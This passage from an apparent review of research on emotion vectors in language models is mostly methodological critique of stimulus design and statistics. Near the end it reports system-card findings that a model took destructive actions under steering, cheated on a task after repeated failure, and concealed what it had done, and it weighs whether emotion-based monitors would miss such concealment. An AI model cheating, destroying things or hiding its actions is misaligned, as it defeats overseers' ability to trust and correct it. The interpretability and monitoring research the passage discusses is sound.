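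The number of texts could account for much of the collapse. One version had ten samples from each of five prompts, and the other had one sample from a single prompt. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of rare emotions, each text contributes 1 unit of emotion signal and 10 units of noise from its topic and wording. Suppose also that the noise spreads over about 100 directions and the true cosines between emotions have a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows how well two similarity tables would agree if a researcher repeated the same study with fresh texts and the model's emotion geometry stayed the same.

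| Texts per emotion | Correlation with the noise-free table | Agreement between two repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 1,200 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Under invented assumptions, a table from one text per emotion would agree with a table from 50 at about 0.02, which is what Jeong found. The match is partly luck, but it shows that noise alone could produce such a figure. The larger version may also have fewer than 50 independent texts per emotion. It used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so ten runs of the same prompt should give the same story. Jeong does not report repeating a single recipe with new texts, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

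Part of the effect of precision may come from differences in the texts. When a model is writing, rounding can tip the choice between two nearly equally likely words, and the rest of the text can then differ. Hollowell compared 16-bit with 32-bit calculations on identical stories, which rules this out, and every emotion vector had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with its counterpart. However, his change in precision was much milder than a reduction to 8 bits, so the two results are not directly comparable.

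### Evidence that the vectors carry over to other texts

Other results suggest that the representations are more stable than this. Hollowell reports that Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) found an emotion representation in later layers that is consistent across datasets. Jeong's result does not contradict this, because he changed the layer, token and number of texts as well as the texts themselves.

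Hollowell also tested his vectors on text written for other purposes. He assembled 47,274 documents from four public collections, including conversations with chatbots, and scored their tokens on each of the 171 vectors. Pairs of vectors that were similar in the story-based map also tended to respond to the same tokens (correlation 0.907). He used the documents where the vectors responded most strongly, so the figure does not describe ordinary text.

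Some of the agreement is also guaranteed by geometry. Suppose co-activation is the correlation between the scores of two vectors, u and v, over many tokens, and C is the covariance matrix of the tokens' activations. Then

correlation of scores = uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu × vᵀCv)

If activations varied equally in every direction, this would equal the cosine of u and v, whatever the documents were about. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, so 0.907 was not guaranteed, but a high value is less surprising than it looks. Random directions with the same cosines between them would give a baseline.

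Hollowell's results on where the vectors peak are more informative about words. When a document contained the emotion word, the matching vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. So the vectors are not simple keyword detectors, which makes sense because Claude was not allowed to use those words in the stories it wrote. Nearby words could still drive the response, because each activation reflects the text before it. For example, the activation at a full stop after "he was terrified" can reflect the word "terrified". Hollowell found that at least 52% of the vectors peak on tokens that express no concept of their own, which makes it hard to tell from the peak alone which words caused it.

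### Why stable and unstable results can both be right

Most of the high agreement comes from studies that changed the model but kept the same texts or the same method for writing them. Jeong gave the models the same passages, and Hollowell ran Gemma 2 27B on new stories that Claude wrote to the original study's design. The low agreement comes from changing the kind of text or how activations were recorded. So a map can be almost the same in several models and still depend on its stimuli.

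The studies also measure different things. Van der Ben and colleagues found that valence was the leading axis at some layer for both writers, which requires only that pleasant and unpleasant emotions be separated. Jeong's similarity tables include every pair of emotions, so they also reflect details, such as whether guilt is closer to sadness or to fear, that can change while the valence axis stays the same.

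Even so, a stable valence axis should prevent agreement from falling as low as 0.02. If the first three components had the variance shares found in Gemma 2 27B and the remaining variance were spread evenly over 16 smaller ones, two maps that shared only the valence axis would have similarity tables that correlated at about 0.6, because the largest component has a disproportionate effect on the similarities. At 0.02, Jeong's two versions do not seem to share even valence. Either one of them was mostly noise, or the eight choices changed what the vectors represent. I think noise is more likely, in the version with a single text per emotion.

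### Testing every writer with every model

Van der Ben and colleagues compared each of their four maps with human ratings but not with the other maps. A larger version of their design could do both. Four writers and four tested models would give 16 maps. Of the 120 pairs of maps, 24 would share a writer, 24 would share a tested model and 72 would share neither.

Maps from the same tested model should agree across writers if the geometry comes mainly from the model, and maps from the same writer's stories should agree across tested models if it comes mainly from the texts. If a model represents its own writing in a special way, this would show up in the four maps where the writer is also the tested model. Splitting each writer's stories into halves would show how well two maps can agree when only the sample changes, a check that Jeong's comparison lacks. All the writers should also use the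 same premises, so that differences in topic are not mistaken for differences in style.

Running static word vectors over the same stories would test van der Ben and colleagues' explanation for the arousal gap. If GloVe also gave a clearer arousal axis on Gemma's stories than on Apertus's, the gap would come largely from vocabulary, such as more words for racing hearts and clenched fists. If only the networks' activations showed the gap, the cause would more likely be something that averaged word vectors lose, such as the order of events.

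At least one of the writers should be human. Claude, Gemma and Apertus have probably learned many of the same conventions for showing emotion in fiction, so maps from their stories could agree with each other more closely than any of them would fit people's own accounts.

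## Scenarios that never name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues banned emotion words from their stories, but this left in the words that usually appear alongside them. Researchers have since tried stricter controls, each of which removes another way for vocabulary alone to reveal the emotion. So far they have used the strictest controls only to test whether models recognise emotions, and the weaker ones to map how models organise them.

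### One scene under six controls

An invented scene about a woman called Ruth shows what each control removes. Each version obeys its own rule and the bans above it.

| Control | The scene | What still gives the emotion away |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Ruth felt grief at her father's funeral." | The emotion word |
| Ban the emotion word | "Ruth was heartbroken at her father's funeral." | A synonym |
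| Ban its synonyms | "Ruth wept at her father's funeral." | Body language |
| Ban all emotional vocabulary and stock body language | "After her father's funeral, Ruth sat in the hall until the caretaker turned off the lights." | "Funeral" |
| Vary the topic within each emotion | "After the theatre's last show, Ruth sat in the hall until the caretaker turned off the lights." | "Last", and other words for endings |
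| Add a matched neutral version | "After the theatre's evening show, Ruth sat in the hall until the caretaker turned off the lights." | The words that differ between the two versions |
| Vary only an appraisal | "Her partner had gambled the theatre away", or "She had gambled the theatre away" | The subject of the sentence |

The fourth version contains no emotion word, smile or tear. But "funeral" often appears in text near "grief" and "mourning", so its static vector probably lies close to theirs. A program that averaged the word vectors could label the scene as grief without working out what had happened to Ruth. If she were an undertaker who drove back from a funeral, washed the hearse and left for a fortnight in Spain, the word "funeral" would still be there, but most readers would take her to be content. "Arrest" is ambiguous in the same way, since an arrest that is bad news for the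 suspect may be very good news for the victim.

Barenholtz criticises word bans on these grounds, and his static vectors identified emotions in stories that obeyed one. *World Properties without World Models* also gives a reason to distrust keyword checks. Reviewers of the research on a pain direction found that keyword counts separated its main set of pain sentences from the controls with an AUC of at most 0.73, and concluded that the separation did not come from vocabulary. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on those sentences, and the 25 language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. Sentences can therefore pass a keyword check while their vocabulary still carries signal.

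A fair defence of word bans is that some leakage is unavoidable. Human readers also use "funeral" to infer grief, and a scene without any word linked to loss would hardly convey loss. Researchers therefore should not aim to remove every telling word. They need texts in which those words alone would suggest the wrong emotion or none.

### Bans, topics and matched neutrals

Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, cite a 2018 competition whose organisers removed only the explicit emotion word from each text and asked systems to infer the emotion. A text about anger that loses "angry" can still contain "furious", so most recent work on emotion vectors also bans synonyms. This method has spread as far as *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 125 stories for each of 23 emotions under the ban, and the researchers built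 emotion vectors from the stories in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The model that writes the stories does not always follow its instructions, and many stories were discarded from Ogunlana's corpus for this reason. A larger model probably follows them more often, but the only way to know how often is to check the finished stories.

Bommana and colleagues go further and reject any sentence that contains one of 71 listed items. Of these, 49 are emotion words and their variants, such as "proud" and "sorrowful". The other 22 are facial expressions, gestures and related words, such as "smiles", "tight jaw" and "visibly". Extra lists for particular emotions add words such as "sobs". The main list includes "nervously" but not "nervous", "anxious" or "thrilled", so those three can get through unless an extra list includes them. Even a complete list of such words would allow "funeral", which suggests sadness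 without naming it.

Varying the topic weakens the link between an emotion and words about a particular topic. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) conveyed grief through bereavement, a destroyed career and the end of a relationship, so words about death could not identify every case. A month later, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) used six domains, each of which can produce any of eight emotions. In the financial domain, theft by a trusted person produces rage, the loss of an inheritance produces grief, and a threat to a child's future produces terror. Words for theft, loss and threat still distinguish these emotions even though the topic is the same.

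A matched neutral version keeps the characters, setting and objects and removes whatever made the scene emotional. In one of Keeman's rage vignettes, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the father checks the fund and finds it has grown by 4%. The texts are nearly the same length, at 82 and 81 words, but the first mentions a zero balance and a withdrawal form while the second mentions deposits and growth, so averaged word vectors might well be enough to distinguish them. The neutral version also contains mildly good news.

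Matching can make emotion vectors more precise as well. Suppose, as in the earlier example of rare emotions, that each text contributes 1 unit of emotion signal and 10 units of noise from its topic and wording. An average over 24 vignettes then carries 10/√24, or about 2.0, units of noise, and its cosine with the true emotion vector is only about 0.44. If a researcher subtracts a neutral version of each vignette, the noise that the two versions share cancels. Write r for the correlation between the noise in the two versions. The variance of the noise changes by a factor of

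2(1 − r)

At r = 0.9 the noise variance falls to a fifth, and the cosine rises to 0.74. Below r = 0.5 the subtraction adds more noise than it removes, so subtracting a loosely matched neutral text can be worse than subtracting nothing.

### Why appraisal theory suits the problem

In appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event. Besides blame and control, the evaluation covers how certain the event is and whether it helps or harms the person's goals. In 1985, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth described emotions as patterns across several such dimensions. Bommana and colleagues give the example of an unannounced snow day, which delights children and dismays parents who have to find childcare.

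Researchers designing stimuli can use the theory mainly to identify which fact to change to produce a different emotion. Bommana and colleagues required every scene to contain a specific trigger for its emotion, and many of their triggers differ from one another in only one respect.

| Emotions | What separates them |
|---|---|
| Anger and sadness | Whether someone is to blame for the harm |
| Sadness and fear | Whether the bad outcome has happened or is still only possible |
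| Joy and excitement | Whether the good outcome has happened or is about to |
| Joy and relief | Whether an earlier threat has passed |
| Pride and gratitude | Whether the person's own effort or someone else's help brought the good outcome |

A few words can change some of these facts. In the last version of the theatre scene, Ruth would probably be angry if her partner had gambled the theatre away and guilty if she had done it herself. The words describing the loss are the same in both cases, so they cannot distinguish anger from guilt.

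Word choice can still give away the emotion slightly in these scenarios. If "she" were the subject in every guilt scene and "her partner" in every anger scene, the subject alone would be enough to identify the emotion. A researcher can prevent this by keeping the sentence fixed and asking what different people in the scene feel. "Her partner had gambled the theatre away" suggests anger in Ruth and perhaps guilt in her partner.

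*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a deeper objection to appraisal theory. The theory can describe guilt as a combination of responsibility and unpleasantness, but unpleasantness is itself an emotional concept. It is also close to valence by definition, so if a researcher varied unpleasantness and then found a valence axis, the result would be close to circular. Blame, certainty and control are better variables because they can change while the scene stays about equally unpleasant.

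The same study could be a model for writing scenes that differ in one feature. It contains 11,902 pairs of sentences built around basic concepts such as wanting and negation, for example "The nurse wants to play the piano" and "The nurse played the piano". Adding a concept can make a sentence longer. In Llama-3.2-1B, a classifier that used only sentence length was right 62% of the time on average, compared with 91% for classifiers trained on activations and tested on new sentence templates. Appraisal studies would need the same check for length, because "no one was to blame" is longer than "he did it".

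*CAREBench* (2026) comes close to varying appraisals alone. The researchers keep a scenario fixed and replace the explanation of the appraisal written by the person who experienced it with one written by an outside reader. They choose cases where the two people's ratings fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, and test whether the model's predicted emotions shift as the human ratings do. The replacement text may differ from the original in much more than one appraisal, so wording could still contribute to any shift. The test also covers only the model's answers, not its internal representations.

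### Ninety-six vignettes and two tasks

For *Whether, Not Which* (March 2026), the clinical psychologist Keeman wrote 96 third-person vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and three topic domains. He used the most intense forms of Plutchik's eight basic emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. He kept emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of inner states out of the vignettes. In one grief vignette, a woman's table is set for two, with cold coffee on it and a photograph and a small urn opposite her seat. He also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics.

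For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from crowd-enVENT, a crowdsourced collection of emotional events. He tested the base and assistant-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each text followed two worked examples of emotion labelling, and he recorded the activation at the colon after "Answer". He then trained linear classifiers on the activations for detection (telling emotional vignettes from neutral texts) and categorisation (telling which of the eight emotions a text conveys). The table gives the AUC for each task at the best layer.

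| Model | Detection, no emotion words | Categorisation, with emotion words | Categorisation, no emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B, assistant | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B, assistant | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

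The keyword-rich set has no neutral texts, so it has no detection score. Detection on the vignettes reached its ceiling between the third and sixth layers, well before categorisation peaked. Keeman compares the categorisation scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies to accuracy, not AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.933 is about 13% of the range above guessing.

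These results are strong evidence against the idea that models can identify emotions only by spotting emotion words. Keeman goes further and concludes that models have two separable mechanisms, one that detects emotional content without keywords and another that categorises it with some help from them. A single emotion map could produce the same gap if neutral texts lay far from all the emotions and the emotions lay closer to one another. If the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width and their averages are d standard deviations apart, the AUC is

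Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 6 gives an AUC above 0.9999, and a distance of 2.5 gives 0.96. The second task is simply harder, and that would be enough to explain why its scores are lower.

Other features of the design make it hard to attribute the drop to missing emotion words. The keyword-rich texts have many authors and no topic control, whereas one psychologist wrote all the vignettes to a plan. Inserting an emotion word into each vignette and repeating the test would measure the words' contribution more cleanly. Categorisation could also depend on topic. Keeman describes splitting the texts into five parts that balance the emotions, but does not mention keeping whole topic domains out of training. With random splits, about 99% of test vignettes would share their emotion and domain with at least one training vignette, so a classifier could identify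 grief vignettes by recognising that they are about bereavement.

Testing classifiers on the kind of text they weren't trained on avoids some of these problems. Classifiers trained on the vignettes reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the keyword-rich texts, and those trained on the keyword-rich texts reached 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes. In every model, the vignette-trained classifiers transferred better. Keeman takes this to mean that the vignettes give a purer emotion signal. The keyword-rich texts may also just be easier to classify, since they contain both a situation and a word that names the feeling.

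Detection classifiers could also be responding to vividness, because Keeman describes the neutral texts as flat and procedural compared with the vignettes. To test this, he wrote 24 vivid neutral texts about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and warehouse work, and scored them with the detection classifier from the assistant-trained Llama-3.2-1B. Their average probability of being emotional was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes, and none scored above 0.5, so vividness probably doesn't explain the classifier's success. But these texts deliberately leave out personal relationships and human stakes, so a classifier that responded to words about families and losses would also pass the test.

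Keeman also reports that the vivid neutral texts averaged 0.32 at layer 0, which he describes as the token embeddings, and that the score fell in later layers. He takes this as evidence that the network resolves a confusion in the vocabulary. However, the colon has the same embedding whatever text comes before it, so its activation would be identical across texts if layer 0 were only the embeddings. Either his layer 0 already includes some processing of context, or the recorded token was a different one. The fall in the scores still suggests that later layers separate vivid description from emotional content, but it isn't a clean comparison with fixed word vectors.

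The strongest claim for two mechanisms comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one text into the model's processing of another. Keeman copied activations from keyword-rich texts into the processing of vignettes. The patch succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of eight pairs when both texts had the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs when the emotions differed. He concludes that the patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then categorises the vignette correctly by itself.

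That conclusion depends on what counts as success. Keeman defines success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. Under this definition, a successful patch from a rage text into a grief vignette would move the answer towards rage, so the patch would have carried the category. But his interpretation holds only if success means that the model gave the vignette's own emotion. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions, and only the model's answers on the 17 pairs could settle which is right.

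### A larger set with three layers of checking

Keeman published *AIPsy-Affect* in April 2026 because the first set was too small for reliable comparisons of geometry. It contains 480 texts in four groups:

| Group | Texts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 192 | Eight emotions × six domains × four vignettes |
| Neutral | 192 | One matched version of each clinical vignette |
| Moderate | 48 | Weaker versions of the same emotions, in three of the domains |
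| Complex neutral | 48 | Vivid texts without people's concerns or emotions |

Keido Labs advertises the set on its website as 480 clinical vignettes, but only half of the texts convey an emotion. The matched neutral texts are the set's main improvement because they keep the people and relationships that the earlier vivid controls left out.

Keeman enforced the ban in three stages. He wrote each vignette without the emotion's name, close synonyms, related forms such as "furiously", or phrases such as "lost his temper". He then checked each vignette against a list built from the NRC Emotion Lexicon and keywords for Plutchik's emotions. Finally, he used VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a word list, to find strongly positive or negative words that the second check missed. He rewrote any vignette that failed until only the situation conveyed the emotion.

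Keeman then validated the finished texts with three automatic tools, two of which he had already used while writing them. The NRC lexicon found slightly fewer emotion-related words in the clinical texts (6.0% of words) than in the neutral ones (7.1%), but this is less reassuring because he had used an NRC-based list to remove such words. VADER still separated the clinical texts from their neutral versions, and the strongly rated words it found included "wrong", "death" and "died", each appearing at least eight times. Keeman points out that none of VADER's strongly rated words names an emotion and that its scores often point the wrong way. The grief vignettes, for example, had a slightly positive median score. He is right that VADER was not detecting emotion names, but the texts still contain situational vocabulary.

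The third tool, a small text classifier trained on GoEmotions comments, was not used in writing the texts. It gave the clinical texts an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.29 for the moderate texts and 0.24 for the neutral texts. But it identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of the clinical texts (about 10 of 192), compared with 82.5% of a keyword-rich comparison set. Keeman concludes that such a classifier can detect from a described situation that a text is emotional, but not which emotion it conveys.

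The low accuracy may be due more to the classifier than to the vignettes. The classifier gave "neutral" an average probability of 0.44, which suggests that it often favoured that label, and "neutral" always counted as a wrong answer. Most of the remaining probability went to disgust, whatever the intended emotion. Bommana and colleagues found a similar failure in classifiers trained on the same Reddit comments. Their best one scored 79.6 on comments with the ten emotions they used and 29.0 on scenes that left emotions unstated. In Keeman's own earlier experiment, activations in larger models also contained plenty of information about the category, with an AUC of 0.98 or higher.

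None of the three tools measures how well averaged static vectors would separate the 192 pairs or the eight emotions. This is the most important missing check, because static vectors could pick up "died" and "withdrawal" as signs of emotion even though no word list treats them as emotion names. It would be easy to run, since Keeman has released the texts.

*AIPsy-Affect* reports no new results from inside a language model. It uses the earlier study of 96 vignettes to illustrate what its design can show. Keido Labs lists an ongoing study, "Orthogonal Subspaces", which reports that detection and categorisation lie along perpendicular directions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016, so this would be weak evidence for two mechanisms unless the directions were closer to perpendicular than chance predicts.

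### What one clinician's vignettes can establish

Both sets come from Keeman alone, and no panel of readers has confirmed that the vignettes convey the emotions he intended. He cites earlier vignettes by Tanja Wingenbach and colleagues, for which readers chose the intended emotion more than 80% of the time. Without such a test, a model's error could reflect a badly written vignette, and there is no human score to compare with the model's.

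Even with high scores, a classifier could be learning Keeman's writing habits as well as the emotions. This is a serious possibility, because van der Ben and colleagues found that changing which model wrote the stories roughly doubled the arousal correlation in both models they tested. The appropriate test is to train the classifier on one clinician's vignettes and score it on another's. Keeman's planned replication with several clinicians should make that possible.

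The texts are all in English and in the third person. He chose the emotions from Plutchik's list, and he warns that the texts therefore do not cover valence–arousal models or appraisal theories.

### One event, two emotions

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, which appeared in September 2026, introduces CHIARO, a set of 1,000 sentences in which one event pleases one person and upsets another. In one scene, Maya sees that her application has been accepted while Jordan, who thought they were applying together, confronts her for submitting it without him. An average of the sentence's word vectors is the same for both people, so it cannot show who feels what. This design controls for words that hint at an emotion better than banning them does, because any word linked to anger is present for Maya as well as Jordan.

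OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes, inspired by posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. Bommana and colleagues told it which trigger each emotion needed and used programs to check the scenes for banned words, sentence length and other problems. Two annotators then labelled the emotions of both characters in every scene, choosing from five pleasant emotions for one character and five unpleasant ones for the other. They agreed on 83.9% of the pleasant labels and 88.5% of the unpleasant ones, and settled the rest by discussion.

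Seven language models made the same choices. Their macro-averaged F1 scores, out of 100, ranged from 59.9 for Qwen3.5-9B to 67.3 for GPT-5.5 and averaged 65.3. Bommana and colleagues give the human score as 93.0, about 26 points above the best model. The human score is inflated because they scored the two annotators against labels the annotators had settled together. If the settled label always matched at least one annotator's choice, 86.2% agreement would produce an average score of about 93%. The agreement rate is a fairer human benchmark and would leave a gap of roughly 19 points.

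Part of that gap may come from how the models use the labels. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 answered "relief" for about 500 of the 1,000 pleasant emotions, although the annotators chose it for 221. It recognised only 20% of the scenes labelled as joy. The triggers limit relief to cases in which an earlier threat has passed, but the models' prompt lists the options without defining them. A student who has just learned that she got into college could reasonably feel relief as well as joy.

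The answer options also weaken the test. The prompt offers only pleasant emotions for one person and only unpleasant ones for the other, so the model is told who is pleased and who is upset. It only has to choose between emotions of the same valence, and the words in the sentence can still help with that choice. Offering all ten options for both people would show whether a model can infer the valence of each person's reaction from the event.

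### Which studies measured geometry

Most of these studies measured recognition. The table lists the strictest control each one used and what it measured.

| Study | Strictest control | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues; Hollowell; van der Ben and colleagues | No emotion word or synonyms | Principal components and their match with human ratings |
| Keeman, 96 vignettes | No emotional vocabulary, three topic domains | Classification, patching and exploratory clustering |
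| Keeman, 480 texts | Matched neutral versions, six domains | Properties of the texts, with no model activations |
| Bommana and colleagues | Two reactions to one event | Models' answers |
| *CAREBench* | The same scenario with different appraisal texts | Models' answers |

No published study appears to have refitted the circumplex to scenarios that differ only in appraisals, or even to Keeman's vignettes. The evidence that valence and arousal are the leading axes therefore still comes from texts written under the weaker word bans, although Hollowell and Sofroniew et al. also used the same hundred topics for every emotion.

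Keeman's exploratory cluster analysis suggests that the kind of text matters. He measured clustering with the silhouette score, which compares each text's average distance to its own group with that to the nearest other group. A score of 0.10 means that the text's own group is about 10% closer.

| Model | Grouped by emotion | Grouped by kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.042 | 0.108 |
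| Llama-3.2-1B, assistant | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3-8B, assistant | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B, assistant | 0.038 | 0.133 |

In four of the six models, a text lay closer to others of its kind, keyword-rich or vignette, than to others with the same emotion. All the scores are low, and the comparison favours the kind of text, because the scores depend on the nearest other group, which is the closest of seven for emotion but the only one for kind of text. The result also can't be attributed to emotion words alone, because the two kinds of text differ in author, topic and style. Keeman suggests that assistant training reorganised Llama-3-8B around emotion, but of the two Gemma-2-9B versions, only the base one is organised by emotion.

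He also compared cosines between the two kinds of text. In the assistant-trained Llama-3-8B, pairs with the same emotion averaged 0.887 and pairs with different emotions 0.780. In the other models the gap was no more than 0.024. Pairs with different emotions averaged as high as 0.96, which implies that he did not subtract the average activation first. If every activation contained a shared part four times as long as its emotion part, two texts with perpendicular emotion parts would still have a cosine of 16/17, or 0.94. Small gaps between high cosines may therefore reflect large differences between emotions.

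Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion cluster across topics, but the results were inconclusive. None of the 48 combinations of model and emotion remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests. Grief had uncorrected p values below 0.01 in two models, and chance would produce a value that low in about one of every hundred tests. He estimates that the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size he observed.

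These vignettes are poorly suited to fitting a circumplex because his eight emotions are at peak intensity and include no calm, pleasant state such as serenity or contentment. Eight emotions are also too few for a comparison with human ratings. If PC1 correlated with valence at 0.72 across eight emotions, as it did across 45 in Gemma, the 95% interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.95. Covering Russell's 28 words with six domains and four vignettes each would take 672 vignettes and as many neutral versions. A study of appraisals would also need versions of each scenario that change only who was to blame or how certain the outcome was.

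## Near-identical texts and interventions on the model

Keeman's vignettes leave out emotion words, but a vignette and its neutral version still differ in many other words. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how well such differences alone can distinguish matched texts. They had two language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as admitting an error and hiding it. The two stories in a pair share a premise, characters, genre and language. A classifier using only word and word-pair frequencies in the English stories still told the two sides apart, with a median AUC of 0.986. Removing this cue requires texts that match almost word for word.

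### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can change a sentence's emotional meaning while keeping nearly all its words. The invented pairs below show four ways to do it.

| What changes | Example | Effect on an average of fixed word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity | "I took 1,000 mg" or "I took 8,000 mg" | The same small shift in any sentence of that length |
| Word order | "The tumour is in the dog, not the child" or "The tumour is in the child, not the dog" | None |
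| A negation | "The tumour is malignant" or "The tumour is not malignant" | A small shift towards the vector for "not" |
| The person in question | "Ruth is calm but Maya is furious", followed by a mention of Ruth or of Maya | One value for the sentence, not one for each person |

The quantity test has a useful arithmetic property. In the sentence "I just took 1000 mg of tylenol for my back pain", the number is one of eleven words. Replacing 1000 with 8000 moves the average by one eleventh of the difference between the two numbers' vectors. The same replacement in "I still have 1000 dollars left to pay for my surgery", also eleven words, moves the average by exactly the same amount, although the larger number is now good news. Write s for a sentence's score on the "afraid" vector. For averaged word vectors,

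[s(8000 mg) − s(1000 mg)] − [s(8000 dollars) − s(1000 dollars)] = 0

A value other than zero requires something that combines the number with its context.

### A dangerous dose and a cheerful message

Sofroniew and colleagues built several templates in which only a number changes. In one, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers record Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation at the last token before its reply. The Decoder reports doses from 500 to 16,000 mg. As the dose rises, activation along the "afraid" vector increases and activation along the "calm" vector falls. The researchers plot these changes but describe only their direction in words, so the result is better evidence that the dose matters than of how much it matters.

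In a second version, examined layer by layer, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants more Tylenol after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The mostly cheerful wording makes this a good test. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no systematic difference. In later layers, activation along the "terrified" vector is higher for the larger dose, and the gap peaks just before the reply.

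Three further tests use words instead of numbers:

- **Context.** A user says that their marriage has been going really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" vector still differs over the shared words. An average over the whole message would also differ, because "good" and "hard" are themselves pleasant and unpleasant words. The informative part is that the difference persists on later, identical tokens.
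- **Negation.** In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion give similar activations at the emotion word. By the late layers, the activation for the negated version has dropped to nearly zero. A table with separate entries for short phrases such as "not happy" could imitate this.
- **People.** In 16 scenarios, one person has one emotion and another person has a different one. When the text mentions one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion rises in later layers while the other stays low. The text contains both emotion words, so their presence cannot explain which vector rises. But the emotions are named, so the test shows that the model links a feeling to a person, not that it infers the feeling.

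A number can still have its own associations. People write about 1,000 mg of Tylenol as an ordinary dose, while very large doses probably appear mostly in text about overdoses, near words such as "emergency". An unusually large number might also raise "afraid" in any sentence. The surgery example would distinguish this from a response to danger, because a general response to large numbers would raise "afraid" there too.

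It would not rule out learned associations between a particular drug and a particular range of doses. Those associations go beyond fixed word vectors because they depend on the combination, but a model could have them without representing anyone's fear. The measurement was also taken just before the reply. Across eight other prompts, activations at that point correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. The rise in "afraid" may therefore largely reflect the alarmed reply that Claude is about to write.

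### Emotions or situations

The dose result has two possible interpretations. The model may represent fear, or it may represent that someone is in danger, which people usually describe in the language of fear. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) applies this distinction to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. On the functional-emotions hypothesis, the vectors correspond to internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive behaviour. On the situational-context hypothesis, the model represents features of the situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action is reversible. An emotion vector then captures only the part of the situation that correlates with emotional language.

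The system card reports that pushing the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while negative emotions reduced them. In other episodes, activation along the "desperate" vector rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task and fell when it found a way to cheat. Peiris argues that a single account based on situations explains both findings more simply. She also cites an episode in which the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose while the model presented an incorrect proof. This is weak evidence against functional emotions, because a person who wrongly believes a proof is correct can also feel satisfied. The situational account is also flexible, since almost any change in an emotion vector can be redescribed as a change in the situation.

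Peiris's main proposal is to run the emotion vectors on two episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features and generated verbal descriptions of the activations, but did not report emotion vector results for them. If the features for concealment are strongly active while the emotion vectors stay flat, the structure that matters for safety lies outside the emotion vectors. She also proposes checking whether features related to cheating become active before or after "desperate" does.

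If emotion vectors stayed flat during concealment, a monitor based on them would miss it. That matters in practice, but it would not show what the vectors represent when they are active. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that emotions cause all misbehaviour, so concealment without emotion is compatible with their view. Active vectors would not settle what they represent either, because a situation that calls for concealment may well correlate with fear. A sharper test would vary danger and fear separately, for example with a climber who stays calm on a failing rope and a passenger who panics on a safe flight. The "afraid" vector would be closer to a representation of danger if it were active for the climber, and closer to one of fear if it were active for the passenger.

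Peiris also suggests a geometric test, which is to calculate the cosines between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. For another feature, associated with unsafe code, the ten nearest emotion vectors have cosines of about 0.13. Squaring this gives 0.017, so each accounts for under 2% of the feature's squared length. Together the 171 vectors could account for much more, so the better measure is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the space they span. As she says, the published data are compatible with both hypotheses.

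### What pushing on a direction can show

Researchers can also change activations directly. Steering adds a vector to the activation h. If R is the typical length of activations at that layer and α sets the strength,

h′ = h + α × R × v / |v|

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction u of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), ablating u gives (0, 4). Steering along u with α = 0.5 and R = 5 gives (5.5, 4).

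If steering along a direction changes the model's answers much more than a random push of the same size, later computations must be sensitive to that direction. This does not show that the model normally relies on it, because steering may produce activations that ordinary text never does. Ablation comes closer to testing normal use, but neither intervention identifies what the direction encodes. For example, if one direction carried danger, fear and the vocabulary of panic together, steering would increase all three.

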